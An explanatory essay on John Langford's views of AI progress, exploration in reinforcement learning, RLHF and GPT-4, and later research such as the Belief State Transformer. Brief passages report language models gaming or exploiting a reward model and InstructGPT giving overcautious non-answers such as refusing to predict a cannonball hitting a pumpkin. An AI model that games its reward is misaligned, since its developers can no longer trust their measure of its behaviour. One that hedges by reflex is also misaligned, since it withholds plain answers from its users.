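# John Langford's writing on AI progress, large language models and the dangers of AI

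## Langford's warnings about overstated AI progress, 2012 to 2018

John Langford is an American machine learning researcher who works on programs that learn from the results of their own actions. He studied physics and computer science at the California Institute of Technology and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, according to his Microsoft Research biography. After posts at IBM, the Toyota Technological Institute in Chicago and Yahoo, he joined Microsoft Research in New York in May 2012, and his CV still lists him there. He writes the blog hunch.net, which also carries guest posts. Much of his research concerns contextual bandits, which are learning problems where a system sees a situation, picks one action and learns the reward of only that action. For example, a news site that chooses a story for a visitor never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked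 on the stories it left out. Agarwal and Langford reported on the Microsoft Research blog that MSN.com began choosing articles with such a system in January 2016, and that clicks rose 26 percent.

Contextual bandits are the one-step case of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. In the general case the actions come in long sequences and the reward may arrive only at the end. The system then has to explore, which means trying actions that look worse than its current best option to find out where they lead. Large language models come from a different line of work. They are neural networks that learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, usually with further training to answer requests. Langford's posts of 2012 to 2018 predate their rise, and he revised his view of these models only after GPT-4 appeared in 2023.

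Langford acknowledged real progress in neural networks. Looking back on 2012, he listed that year's achievements in deep learning (neural networks with many layers): a win in a Kaggle data-prediction contest, wide adoption in speech recognition, industry support and gains in image recognition. He called this "a significant capability breakout" and a rare event in research. He concluded only that anyone with a real application and plenty of data should look into the method. Soon afterwards he was teaching a course at New York University with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

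### The AlphaGo post

On March 14, 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already won its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Langford published a post congratulating the company and objecting to how others interpreted the result. He disputed a line in Wired about machines having conquered the last games and a claim on the forum Slashdot that "true AI" needed no more big breakthroughs, writing, "The truth is nowhere close." *Communications of the ACM* later reprinted the post in a column by Langford, Meyer and Guzdial (2016), *The Solution to AI, What Real Researchers Do, and Expectations For CS*.

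AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which Langford described as judging a position by playing the game out from it at random many times. Researchers had known for a decade that this works unusually well in Go, so AlphaGo's victory might owe something to a peculiarity of the game. Langford was unsure whether the method would carry over to board games where random playouts are less informative ("Maybe? It will be interesting to see").

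Langford also discussed DeepMind's program that had learned to play dozens of old Atari video games. Its results were "very fun", he wrote, but obviously unimpressive on about a quarter of the games. He hypothesized that it did poorly on these because it explored only locally, using a rule called epsilon-greedy, which usually took the action it rated best and occasionally a random one. It had no global exploration, meaning it could not deliberately seek out situations it had not yet tried. Theorists had published global methods in 1993, 1998 and 2006, with proofs that they were exponentially more efficient. Practitioners did not use them because they relied on tables with one entry per situation, and a video screen can show too many different images for a table to list.

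Langford ended the post by warning against exaggeration. He thought people in the field understood these limits but news reports were omitting them, and that a cycle of overpromise and bust would leave the field worse off.

### A chain of thirty choices

The importance of exploration is easiest to see in a toy problem. A player makes a chain of 30 choices between left and right. At each step, one option leads forward and the other leads back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. Langford calls this structure a keylock in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. A player choosing at random gets all 30 right about once in 1.07 billion (2^30) attempts. The epsilon-greedy rule doesn't help, because it makes random moves around a favourite choice, and the player has no sensible favourite until it finds the first reward.

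A player who keeps notes tries left at each new position and, if that leads back to the start, writes down "right" for that position. Each failed attempt shows the correct move at one position, so the player fails at most 30 times before succeeding and makes no more than 495 moves in total.

The theorems extend this to worlds that also involve chance. With S states and A actions, random exploration can need on the order of A^S tries. The method in Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), which Langford cited in its 1998 version, needs on the order of S²A. Delayed Q-learning, which Langford and four co-authors published in 2006, needs on the order of SA. For the chain, these expressions come to about a billion, 1,800 and 60, though the last two leave out logarithmic factors and the extra tries needed for greater accuracy.

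But the notebook only works if the player can tell that it has been somewhere before. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2019), Langford pointed out that a megapixel camera has at least two to the power of one million possible inputs, so a robot with a camera never sees the same thing twice. He also said he had decided that his own breakthrough on these problems was "meaningless", which is why he moved to contextual bandits around 2007. There he gave up long sequences of actions in exchange for algorithms that work regardless of how many different observations exist.

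A month before the AlphaGo post, Langford had returned to the problem of learning over sequences of actions. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) proved that an algorithm can explore globally with no dependence on the number of distinct observations, provided that those observations come from a small number of hidden states, actions have fixed consequences and the current observation is enough to choose well. Their bound on the number of episodes grows as MK²H⁶/ε³ times the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, where M is the number of hidden states at each step, K the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the shortfall they tolerate. For the 30-step chain (M = 2, K = 2, H = 30), MK²H⁶ alone is nearly six billion, which is worse than guessing. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and it is far better than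 guessing on longer chains because H⁶ grows much more slowly than 2^H. But the algorithm also had to enumerate every candidate policy, and Langford rightly called the solution "still far from practical".

### What readers objected

Some of the comments under the post were abusive, but several had substance. One reader pointed out that the Slashdot claim was a single remark by an unknown user, and that the Wired article focused on Go and made only modest claims beyond board games. As an example, the reader quoted a passage saying that many of the technologies behind AlphaGo were already running inside some of the largest internet companies. A reply, evidently from Langford, said the passage was false because he knew of no such company using either Monte Carlo tree search or deep Q-learning (the Atari method). Another reader responded that Google made wide use of deep learning, AlphaGo's other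 main component. The critics had the stronger case, since Langford had shown that exaggerated claims existed but not that the public believed them.

A more technical objection concerned his research programme. This reader wrote that the "very principled" methods in computer Go had nearly always lost to ad hoc ones, and that neural network research was more likely than contextual bandits to solve exploration. The reply, again evidently Langford's, was that most of his theory does not depend on how a system represents what it has learned, and that neural networks are one way to put it into practice. He largely conceded the rest, agreeing that theory typically can't handle all the peculiarities of a real application. A third commenter defended theory, noting that AlphaGo's search descends from a bandit algorithm backed by a proof.

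### What later systems settled

The doubt about other board games lasted 21 months, until *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. At shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 90 of 100 games against the program Elmo and lost eight. It used tree search, although most experts thought a rival kind of search was inherently better for these games.

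Langford's premise still holds in a way, because AlphaZero did not judge positions by random playouts, the part of the recipe he had singled out as peculiar to Go. A neural network estimated the value of each position the search reached, and it was selective enough that AlphaZero needed to search only 80 thousand positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. The answer to his question was still clearly yes. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong, although DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.

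Atari took longer, and the evidence on his hypothesis is mixed. A taxonomy in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) supports him on the worst cases, listing *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye* among the games where local exploration is not enough. But later agents did well on much of the weak quarter without any global exploration. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that R2D2, an earlier agent that still explored by occasional random moves, beat the human benchmark on 52 of 57 games, and that MuZero, another earlier agent, did so on 51. Beating that benchmark is a different test from Langford's "unimpressive", so the fractions are not exactly comparable.

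Exploration methods did solve most of the remaining games. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a simple one, and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks a promising one, returns to it, makes random moves from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. A second phase then uses the best runs to train a policy that can cope with random disturbances. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore scored 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human. On *Pitfall!*, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules, it scored 6,954, just above the human average.

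Ecoffet and colleagues used the notebook from the chain of thirty choices. To keep it small enough to be usable, they shrank each screen to a coarse thumbnail, so that similar-looking screens counted as the same place. They also returned to earlier situations by restoring a saved state of the game, which nobody can do outside a simulator. In *Pervasive Simulator Misuse with Reinforcement Learning*, written after AlphaGo's successors had appeared, Langford urged people who only want to solve a simulated problem to use this "reset cheat", but added that it is no use to anyone who wants algorithms for the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that returns to earlier situations by playing the game, without restoring a saved state.

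Agent57, from DeepMind, was the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. Its designers gave it an extra reward for novelty, both within a single game and over its whole training, and used a bandit algorithm to decide how much it should explore at each stage. Ecoffet and colleagues objected that its test conditions were easier, because the games ran almost without randomness. Agent57 passed the human score on *Skiing* only after 78 billion frames, about 41 years of continuous play. A later agent, described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), needed far less data. It scored about 41,000 on *Alien* after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion.

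*Skiing* fits Langford's hypothesis poorly. The game adds up its penalties and delivers them at the end, so the hard part is working out which early mistake caused a late loss. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that R2D2 could beat the human benchmark there without a new exploration method, once they made it give more weight to distant rewards. Langford had treated short-sightedness as a consequence of local exploration, but in *Skiing* it could be fixed separately.

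Langford's diagnosis was therefore right about the hardest games but too broad for the weak quarter as a whole. The fixes came from engineering heuristics, much as the sceptical commenter had predicted, while provable methods developed alongside them. In a 2020 guest post on the blog, one of Langford's co-authors presented *HOMER* (2020), an algorithm for global exploration with rich observations, and illustrated it with a combination lock.

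### The bubble post of 2018

Langford wrote about overstatement again in June 2018, this time focusing on money and people. *When the bubble bursts…* opens by listing signs of a bubble. Submissions to NIPS, the field's main conference, were up 50 percent to about 4,800, and the reviewing system was under strain. Public figures often overclaimed what AI could do. Money "rains from the sky" on startups with a good story, and somebody had set up a fake conference website.

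Langford thought the AI boom was partly a bubble and partly a revolution. Deep networks had transformed vision and speech recognition, and machine learning had plenty of real uses, but he found it hard to believe that there was no bubble. He worried about how many researchers now worked in company units that had yet to justify their high cost. He declined to predict when the bubble would burst, saying it could happen that day or in several years, all at once or piecemeal. The Next Web's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* (2018) presented the post as a case for an impending "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest, which is a stronger claim than he had made. On the 2019 podcast he spoke of "a lot of froth" but allowed that, with enough real successes, there might be no winter.

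Langford's post is too vague to be proved wrong as a forecast. Most of the signs he listed were signs of growth, and the growth continued. More than 20,000 researchers came when the conference, by then called NeurIPS, met in San Diego, and Hemmadi, in *Nobody is talking about a bubble at the world's biggest AI research*, found them busy discussing how AI systems work. That isn't strong evidence against a bubble, since a full conference was one of Langford's reasons for suspecting one.

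The post was mainly career advice. Langford told researchers to prefer clearly valuable ventures to costly ones and real problems to synthetic ones, and to look for solutions that apply widely. A commenter objected that the dot-com crash had taken down excellent companies along with the bad. Langford also told researchers to ask whether they were working on "intelligence imitation or intelligence creation", because creation "ends up being more valuable in the long term".

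He didn't define the two terms. He came closest on the podcast a year later, when he said that supervised learning takes expertise from people, while reinforcement learning takes information from the world and can find solutions its designers had not thought of. If that is what he meant, board games support his point. AlphaGo started from records of human games, and AlphaZero, which used none, surpassed it after eight hours of training.

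With text, by contrast, the strongest AI systems were built on predicting the next word that a person wrote, which is about as pure a form of imitation as there is. A researcher who took the advice literally in 2018 and avoided language modelling would have missed the most valuable work of the following years. Langford could defend the advice by pointing to the words "in the long term" and to the reinforcement learning that developers add on top. In *An AI Miracle Malcontent*, his 2023 post on GPT-4, he counted both next-word prediction and reinforcement learning as vital ingredients. But that defence makes the advice much less useful, because if created intelligence starts with imitation on a huge scale, a researcher gains little from being told to pick one over the other. Judging by his CV, Langford's most recent research programme is on transformers, the type of network that language models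 use.

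## How Langford explained GPT-4's abilities

In *An AI Miracle Malcontent* (2023), Langford wrote that he had thought of language models as "really good autocomplete" until GPT-4 surprised him. He now saw a dialogue agent with "a significant scope of reasoning and intelligence". OpenAI had released GPT-4 on March 14, and he finished the post no earlier than March 29, when *Time* published an editorial he responds to in it, by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. ChatGPT had been out for four months by then, but he does not credit it with changing his mind. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, a much later post about leaving Microsoft, he recalled learning from ChatGPT's release that research at Microsoft had to be more organized to succeed.

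Langford was unhappy with simply accepting GPT-4, because it felt to him as if a miracle had happened. He objected that someone who regards GPT-4 as a miracle may expect more miracles or none, and has no way to reason about which is likelier or how to prepare. So he tried to explain the system by ordinary causes. Because OpenAI had not published how it built GPT-4, he relied on an earlier OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a model called InstructGPT. He called the resulting explanation his "best guess".

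### Three ingredients

Langford guessed that OpenAI had been the first to combine next-word prediction on a vast amount of internet text, a large deep transformer, and a small amount of reinforcement learning on top.

He said he had no idea how much text was involved, but wouldn't be surprised by a million lifetimes of reading. That was probably too high. In *Headroom for AI development*, written after the reasoning models o1 and R1 appeared, he estimated that a person takes in about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by age 31, and cited speculation that GPT-4 had learned from ten thousand times as many. His argument needs only a very large amount of text, so an overestimate would hardly weaken it. He thought OpenAI had chosen next-word prediction because a simple objective is easy to scale up, and he allowed that a better one might exist. He thought language was special because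 it is the best expression of conscious thought. People cannot really use language without thinking, so their text carries traces of their thinking.

The network that learns from all this is a transformer. Langford gave two reasons for its success. It has "soft attention", which lets it look up relevant information elsewhere in the text in a way that training can gradually adjust, and it runs efficiently on graphics processors. He guessed that OpenAI used more than thousands of these processors but fewer than millions. He also argued that reducing prediction errors pushes a many-layered network to develop useful internal abstractions. His explanation of how a text predictor came to reason depends mostly on this claim, which he asserted in one sentence without evidence.

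In Langford's account, reinforcement learning "awakens" a dialogue agent that the text predictor already contains in some form. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* gives an example of a model before this stage. The writer typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with no further training. Instead of answering, the model continued the sentence with an invented remark about a president who had resigned under fire, because on the internet the words after a question are often not its answer. Langford thought that careful prompting could get such a model to do many tasks, but only awkwardly.

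The word "first" in his guess is doubtful, because Ouyang and colleagues took their method from two earlier projects, which had used it to continue texts in a given style and to write summaries. Ouyang and colleagues applied it more broadly, to whatever customers asked for. InstructGPT also combined all three ingredients a year before GPT-4, so the combination alone can't explain why GPT-4 changed Langford's mind when InstructGPT had not. The difference must come from scale or from something OpenAI did not disclose.

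### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI began with GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

In the second step the contractors ranked answers that the models had produced, between four and nine for each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. For each pair of answers to a prompt x, training reduces the quantity

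−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If two scores are equal, the reward model in effect predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer the first answer. If the first score is higher by 2, the prediction is 88 percent.

The third step needed no new human judgements. The language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. Each whole answer counted as one action, and the episode ended with its score. Ouyang and colleagues call this "a bandit environment", so the last ingredient in Langford's account was close to his own speciality. They also penalized the model for drifting too far from the one produced in the first step,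 because a model trained too hard to raise its score learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This training had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, so they mixed in more next-word prediction, which reversed most of the decline.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They still preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 got a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

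Langford summarized the paper by writing that reinforcement learning was worth "2 to 3 orders of magnitude improvement in the quality of response". The paper supports a weaker statement. GPT-3 was about 135 times larger than the small InstructGPT, but that is a difference of 2.1 orders of magnitude in model size, not quality, and nothing in the results points to three. Nobody measured quality on a scale where "a hundred times better" would mean anything. The closest measure is a comparison at equal size, in which contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had the worked examples.

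Reinforcement learning also accounted for only part of the gain. A good prompt helped GPT-3 noticeably, and training it to imitate the contractors helped more. InstructGPT won 73 percent of comparisons against a 175-billion-parameter model that had been through only the imitation step, and that figure comes closest to isolating the effect of the reinforcement learning Langford was praising. The effect is still large for the amount of computing involved. The final training of the biggest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2 percent of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed.

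He also credited reinforcement learning with curbing the model's "inherited tendency to mimic internet flamebait". The results for InstructGPT only partly support this, since training mainly made that model better at following instructions. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

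### The information puzzle

Langford argued for using reinforcement learning because there are many ways to say the same thing. Supervised learning treats one wording as right and all others as wrong, so the training examples conflict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this by first learning what people reward and then training for it. But he found it remarkable that this two-step approach works, because it is "counter to the information processing inequality".

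The inequality, usually called the data processing inequality, concerns mutual information. I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much a person who knows Y can tell about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

If the model from the first step is held fixed, the contractors' rankings affect the final language model only through the reward model's scores, so the final model can't contain more information about the rankings than the reward model does. Letting the language model write new answers doesn't add any such information, since no person judges those answers.

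The rankings contained little information to begin with. Putting nine answers in order conveys at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits. If every one of the 33,000 prompts had nine answers and one ranking, the whole set would hold about 76 kilobytes, which supports Langford's remark that the amount of reinforcement learning data was tiny. With so little data, training a separate reward model looks wasteful, because some of the information may get lost at that stage. A developer could instead train the language model on the rankings directly. Methods that do this, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), also avoid treating a single wording as correct. So Langford's point about wordings explains why a developer would collect preferences, but not why they would train a reward model.

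*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first sharpens the same puzzle by proving that the two routes end at exactly the same model if the reward model and the language model can express the same functions and training finds the true optimum. Suppose the reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). The best language model for those scores, if it is also rewarded for keeping its answers varied, produces each answer with a probability proportional to e^r(y). The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities is then r(y₁) − r(y₂), the same difference the reward model was trained to fit. Finding the best scores and finding the best language model are therefore the same problem.

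In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that the two-step route produced clearly better results than training directly on preferences, with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained models from the open Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting model, preference data and optimizer for both routes. In the two-step route, the language model wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. This route could also improve a model that had already been trained directly on the same preferences.

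They then tested several explanations. If the extra machine-labelled examples only made optimization easier, more of them should have helped further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. The advantage of reward models also remained with a narrow dataset, where it should have vanished if it came only from their ability to learn from a wider variety of data.

They favour the explanation that judging an answer is simpler than producing one, and they illustrate it with a maze. A system can learn what counts as success from only some examples of paths that reach the exit without going through a wall, but to learn directly how to walk the maze, it has to learn which way to turn at every square. With limited data, training is therefore more likely to find the simple rule for judging paths than the complicated rule for walking the maze. Reinforcement learning then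 searches only among the walking rules that some simple judging rule would rate best.

This answer is consistent with the inequality, which limits how much information is available but doesn't address how easily a learning algorithm can use it. The direct method has the same 76 kilobytes but must use them to search a much larger space.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing nearly as simple as judging. The two-step route then gained about one percentage point at most, compared with 10 to 12 points in their experiments with full summaries and varying amounts of data. Second, they replaced the judge with a formula that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A system would need to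 know the human summary to apply this formula, and could then copy it. The two-step route gained nothing in this test.

The second test is more convincing because further direct training still raised the score slightly, which shows there was room to improve, whereas two-word summaries may leave little for any method to gain. The evidence covers only one task and fairly small models, and the authors say only that they failed to refute their hypothesis. Still, the hypothesis is a better answer than Langford had in 2023. InstructGPT is consistent with it, since OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter language model.

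### The ghost of the internet

Langford summed up GPT-4 as the "ghost of the internet". Its answers were about as useful and correct as a reply on the best available forum, but they arrived in seconds. He also called it an artificial savant. It seemed to him superhuman, or at least better than he was, at summarizing and imitating a style, while its spatial and reasoning abilities were impressive but more limited.

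If this explanation is right, GPT-4's performance on a subject should depend on how well the internet covers it. Langford's experience fit this, as he found GPT-4 fairly solid on medicine but "sketchy" on fan designs for the game *BattleTech*. It sometimes made egregious errors with full confidence, as people on forums also do. He did not trust it with mathematics and often found its reasoning and abstraction shaky, though he was deeply impressed that it could reason and abstract at all.

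Other faults may come from the contractors who rated the model's answers. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Few people on a forum would be so cautious. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned this caution from the contractors, whose instructions told them to reward humility. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quotes a harsher verdict from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who called the reward model "just a vibe check". He argued that it measures what looks good to raters and that a language model soon learns to game it. GPT-4's answers therefore reflected the raters' preferences as well as the internet, and Langford's image leaves out the raters.

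He has kept the core of the idea. In a later blog post on testing AI systems, he wrote that training on the internet puts "many personalities" into a model, some of them undesirable. His notes on programming with Anthropic's Claude come closer to the original idea, describing something like the *BattleTech* problem at a much higher level of ability. He estimated that AI agents had multiplied his programming output by between 10 and 100, but he suspected that the difficulty of the problems they could handle depended on how many existing codebases had already solved them. The agents needed a lot of guidance on core systems work, where a feature for saving and resuming a job took him a month of intermittent effort.

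### Driving and mathematics since 2023

Langford wrote that driving was "out" for GPT-4 because nobody can really describe the task. This would already have been wrong about AI in general, since Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, had been carrying the public around Phoenix in driverless cars since October 2020. It has since expanded to other American cities. But Waymo's cars rely on cameras, radar, laser sensors and records of actual driving. They learned from the kind of data that Langford thought text could not replace, so their success is compatible with his reason.

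The evidence against Langford is much clearer in mathematics, if his remark is read as describing a lasting limit. By late 2026, AI systems were proving new theorems and had settled famous open problems, some with proofs that a computer had checked line by line. Langford was describing one model in the spring of 2023 and did not predict that its successors would stay bad at mathematics. But no forum could have supplied those proofs, so his comparison with a forum reply no longer works for such systems.

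In a passage about danger in the 2023 post, Langford also wrote that GPT-4 was using "the borrowed intelligence of the internet" and would have no interesting capabilities without it. This is still a reasonable account of where the ability starts, since language models still begin by predicting human text, but it doesn't account well for how far the ability can go. Karpathy complained in 2024 that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning, with a reward as objective as winning a game, on a language model at scale in an open domain. Mathematics offers something close to such a reward, because a program can check an answer or a formal proof. Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, both capable of complex reasoning, were trained by reinforcement learning on answers the models produced themselves. When a program checks its answers, a model can learn that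 an argument works even if no person has ever written it down. AlphaZero had learned chess in much the same way, and Langford seems to have favoured this kind of learning in his 2018 advice.

Under a strict reading of the inequality, a proof adds no information, since it follows from axioms already in the textbooks, but this is equally true of human proofs. A paper from January 2026, quoted by the forum commenter kingstnap, treats this as a paradox, because deterministic steps can't increase information, yet mathematicians gain new knowledge by reasoning from axioms. The measure ignores the work of getting from the axioms to the theorem, which is what people usually mean by mathematical intelligence. A system that does this work has borrowed from the internet, much as a mathematician borrows from teachers and books, but the theorem it proves is new.

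## What Langford thinks AI systems still lack

Langford also wrote in *An AI Miracle Malcontent* (2023) that the meaning of "GPT5" was unclear, but that he expected AI to need "substantial shifts in core algorithms/representations" before it could master other forms of intelligence. He named memory, skill formation, information gathering and optimized decision making, but did not define them.

In ordinary usage, memory means using something learned long ago, as when a lawyer recalls a remark a client made last spring. Skill formation means getting better at a task through practice and staying better, as a new employee does over the first six months. Gathering information, as a doctor does by ordering a blood test before choosing a treatment, is close to the exploration Langford had studied for years. A shop makes an optimized decision when it works out how much stock to order for the highest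 profit.

Langford gave no argument for the forecast at the time, but he later supplied much of one in *Headroom for AI development*, which he wrote with help from the researchers Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb. The post is undated, but it must date from January 2025 or later because it mentions R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released that month (Zvi 2025, *AI #100*).

### Arguing from babies, spiders and squirrels

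Langford uses "headroom" to mean the gap between what AI systems do now and what is clearly possible. To find it, he looks for living things that do something with far less data, or a far smaller brain, than current AI would need. These examples show that the task can be done with those resources, so the limitation must lie in current methods.

He also cites past cases in which one method displaced another. Speech researchers spent decades on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, before deep learning displaced them. Deep learning also displaced support vector machines, an older way of sorting data into classes, and transformers later displaced convolutional networks. This is the weaker part of his case, because he lists only new methods that succeeded. He didn't expect transformers to vanish, and thought further advances would probably build on them.

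The gap Langford works out most fully is in learning language. A person reads about 300 words a minute (the post has "per second", evidently a slip), or 6.5 tokens a second at 1.3 tokens per word. Speech is about half as fast, and people spend much of the day asleep or doing things without words, so he estimates an average of one token a second. At that rate, a billion tokens takes almost 32 years. His figure for GPT-4 is ten thousand times as large, which would be 10 trillion tokens.

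One token a second is a high estimate, since it comes to about 66,000 words a day from birth. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh assumes 2,000 words an hour and arrives at 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of the newest models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap nearly a million-fold. His numbers give a factor of 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion, so Langford's factor of ten thousand is on the low side.

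Langford argues from the size of the genome that babies can't be born with much of what a language model has to learn. Humans and chimpanzees differ by about 35 million base pairs after roughly 10 million years apart. If half of those changes happened on the human side, and language evolved in the last million years, at most 1.75 million base pairs can encode it. That is 3.5 million bits, about a hundred thousand times fewer than the number of parameters in a modern language model. Even a billion base pairs for everything in the brain would fall short by a factor of a hundred.

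This rules out a genome that stores something like a trained language model, but evolution could still have found a better way to learn, which might take few bits to write down. Dwarkesh thinks that is roughly what happened, and Langford allows that the brain's sparse wiring may help. But if evolution did find a better learning method, Langford is right that one exists.

Counting sight and hearing weakens the estimate more. Langford cites a paper that puts conscious processing in the brain at only 10 bits a second, which would make the other senses almost irrelevant. He then assumes, more generously, that a picture is worth a thousand words. On that assumption, a person would take in a trillion tokens by age 31, and the gap would shrink from a factor of ten thousand to a factor of ten. Dwarkesh replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are no less intelligent, which suggests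 that most of it matters little for general intelligence.

Bigger networks also learn more from each token, so size alone might close the gap. Dwarkesh tests this with the scaling law from a paper known as Chinchilla, which predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

If a developer has divided a computing budget optimally between network size and data, the size term in the error is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the error. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Size could therefore make up for the sensory version of Langford's gap but would fall far short of making up for the language-only version.

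Langford concedes that a company may not care, because it can often collect more data. Dwarkesh makes the business case more strongly, arguing that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Langford replies that some data is scarce whatever the budget, such as robot demonstrations, one user's preferences or speech in a language that a translator has never encountered.

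The second gap is a very small model that can cope with the physical world, and Langford asks whether anyone can build one. The *Portia* spider has a brain a million times smaller than a human's, yet it can plan a route to its prey and follow it for up to an hour. Langford estimates that 100 million numbers could represent its neural connections and that a modest processor could run them in real time. His example for language is Alex, a grey parrot that used a modest vocabulary with a brain a hundredth the weight of a human's, but he admits that Alex's abilities were too limited to be strong evidence. The spider shows that a compact solution exists, but evolution may have needed an enormous number of spiders to find it, so the example is little evidence of whether a training method could.

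The last gap is in long-term memory and planning. Langford estimates that a squirrel takes in billions of visual tokens between burying food and returning for it months later. Dwarkesh writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that an hour of video comes to about a million tokens, and that the language model Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for every token it holds in context. By those figures, a squirrel awake 12 hours a day for three months would see about 1.1 billion tokens, and a transformer that kept them all would need about 350 terabytes. The squirrel presumably keeps a short summary. Langford wants AI systems to do the same, and dislikes the usual workaround of wrapping a language model in a program that handles memory and planning for it. He points out that in speech and vision, systems that learned the whole task eventually beat systems assembled from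 separate parts.

### The Belief State Transformer

Langford had already begun working on such summaries. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, describes a network trained to read a text from both ends. One part summarizes the beginning up to some point, and another summarizes an ending that starts later. The network uses both summaries to predict the token just after the beginning and the token just before the ending. Training can use every pairing of a beginning with a later ending, so a text of T tokens gives on the order of T² training examples, compared with T in ordinary training.

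A belief state is a summary of the past that holds everything useful for predicting the future. Hu and colleagues prove that an ideally trained network of this kind must produce one. The probability of any continuation can be calculated backward, starting with the last token given the beginning, then the second-to-last given the beginning and the last, and so on. The network has learned to make these predictions with its summary as the only source of information about the beginning, so the summary must be enough to generate the whole continuation. Ordinary next-word training does not guarantee this, because the network can look up earlier words at each step.

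They tested the idea on a puzzle from earlier research that uses a star graph, which has a centre with several arms. The model is given all the links and the endpoint of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to that endpoint. Only the first step requires a choice, because every point beyond the centre has just one link onward. In training, an ordinary transformer sees the correct path so far, so it soon learns to copy the next link and ignore the goal.

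After that, the only thing left to learn is the first step. Hu and colleagues prove that learning it is then at least as hard as parity, the problem of telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only some of the bits gives no hint of the answer, so nothing guides training by small corrections. The model ends up picking an arm at random and succeeds half the time with two arms, or a fifth of the time with five.

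The Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of star that Hu and colleagues tried, with up to five arms or paths of up to 20 points. Working back from the goal involves no choice, and the backward predictions force the network to learn that route. When they removed either the backward predictions or the part that reads the ending, the network fell back to guessing. A model that predicted the whole path at once did well on the smallest star but failed on the others.

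The evidence on real text was thinner. Hu and colleagues had small models fill gaps in children's stories, and GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred their model's output to a standard method's 64 percent of the time, with a confidence interval from 54 to 74. In *Belief state transformers*, a talk at Microsoft Research on February 25, Langford (2025) put the advantage at "about a factor of three", but 64 percent is less than two to one. He credited the advantage to better self-evaluation. He said an ordinary model judges a draft with the same machinery that wrote it, which he compared to grading yourself, whereas the new model can check how well a draft leads into the given ending. He called scaling up the biggest open question.

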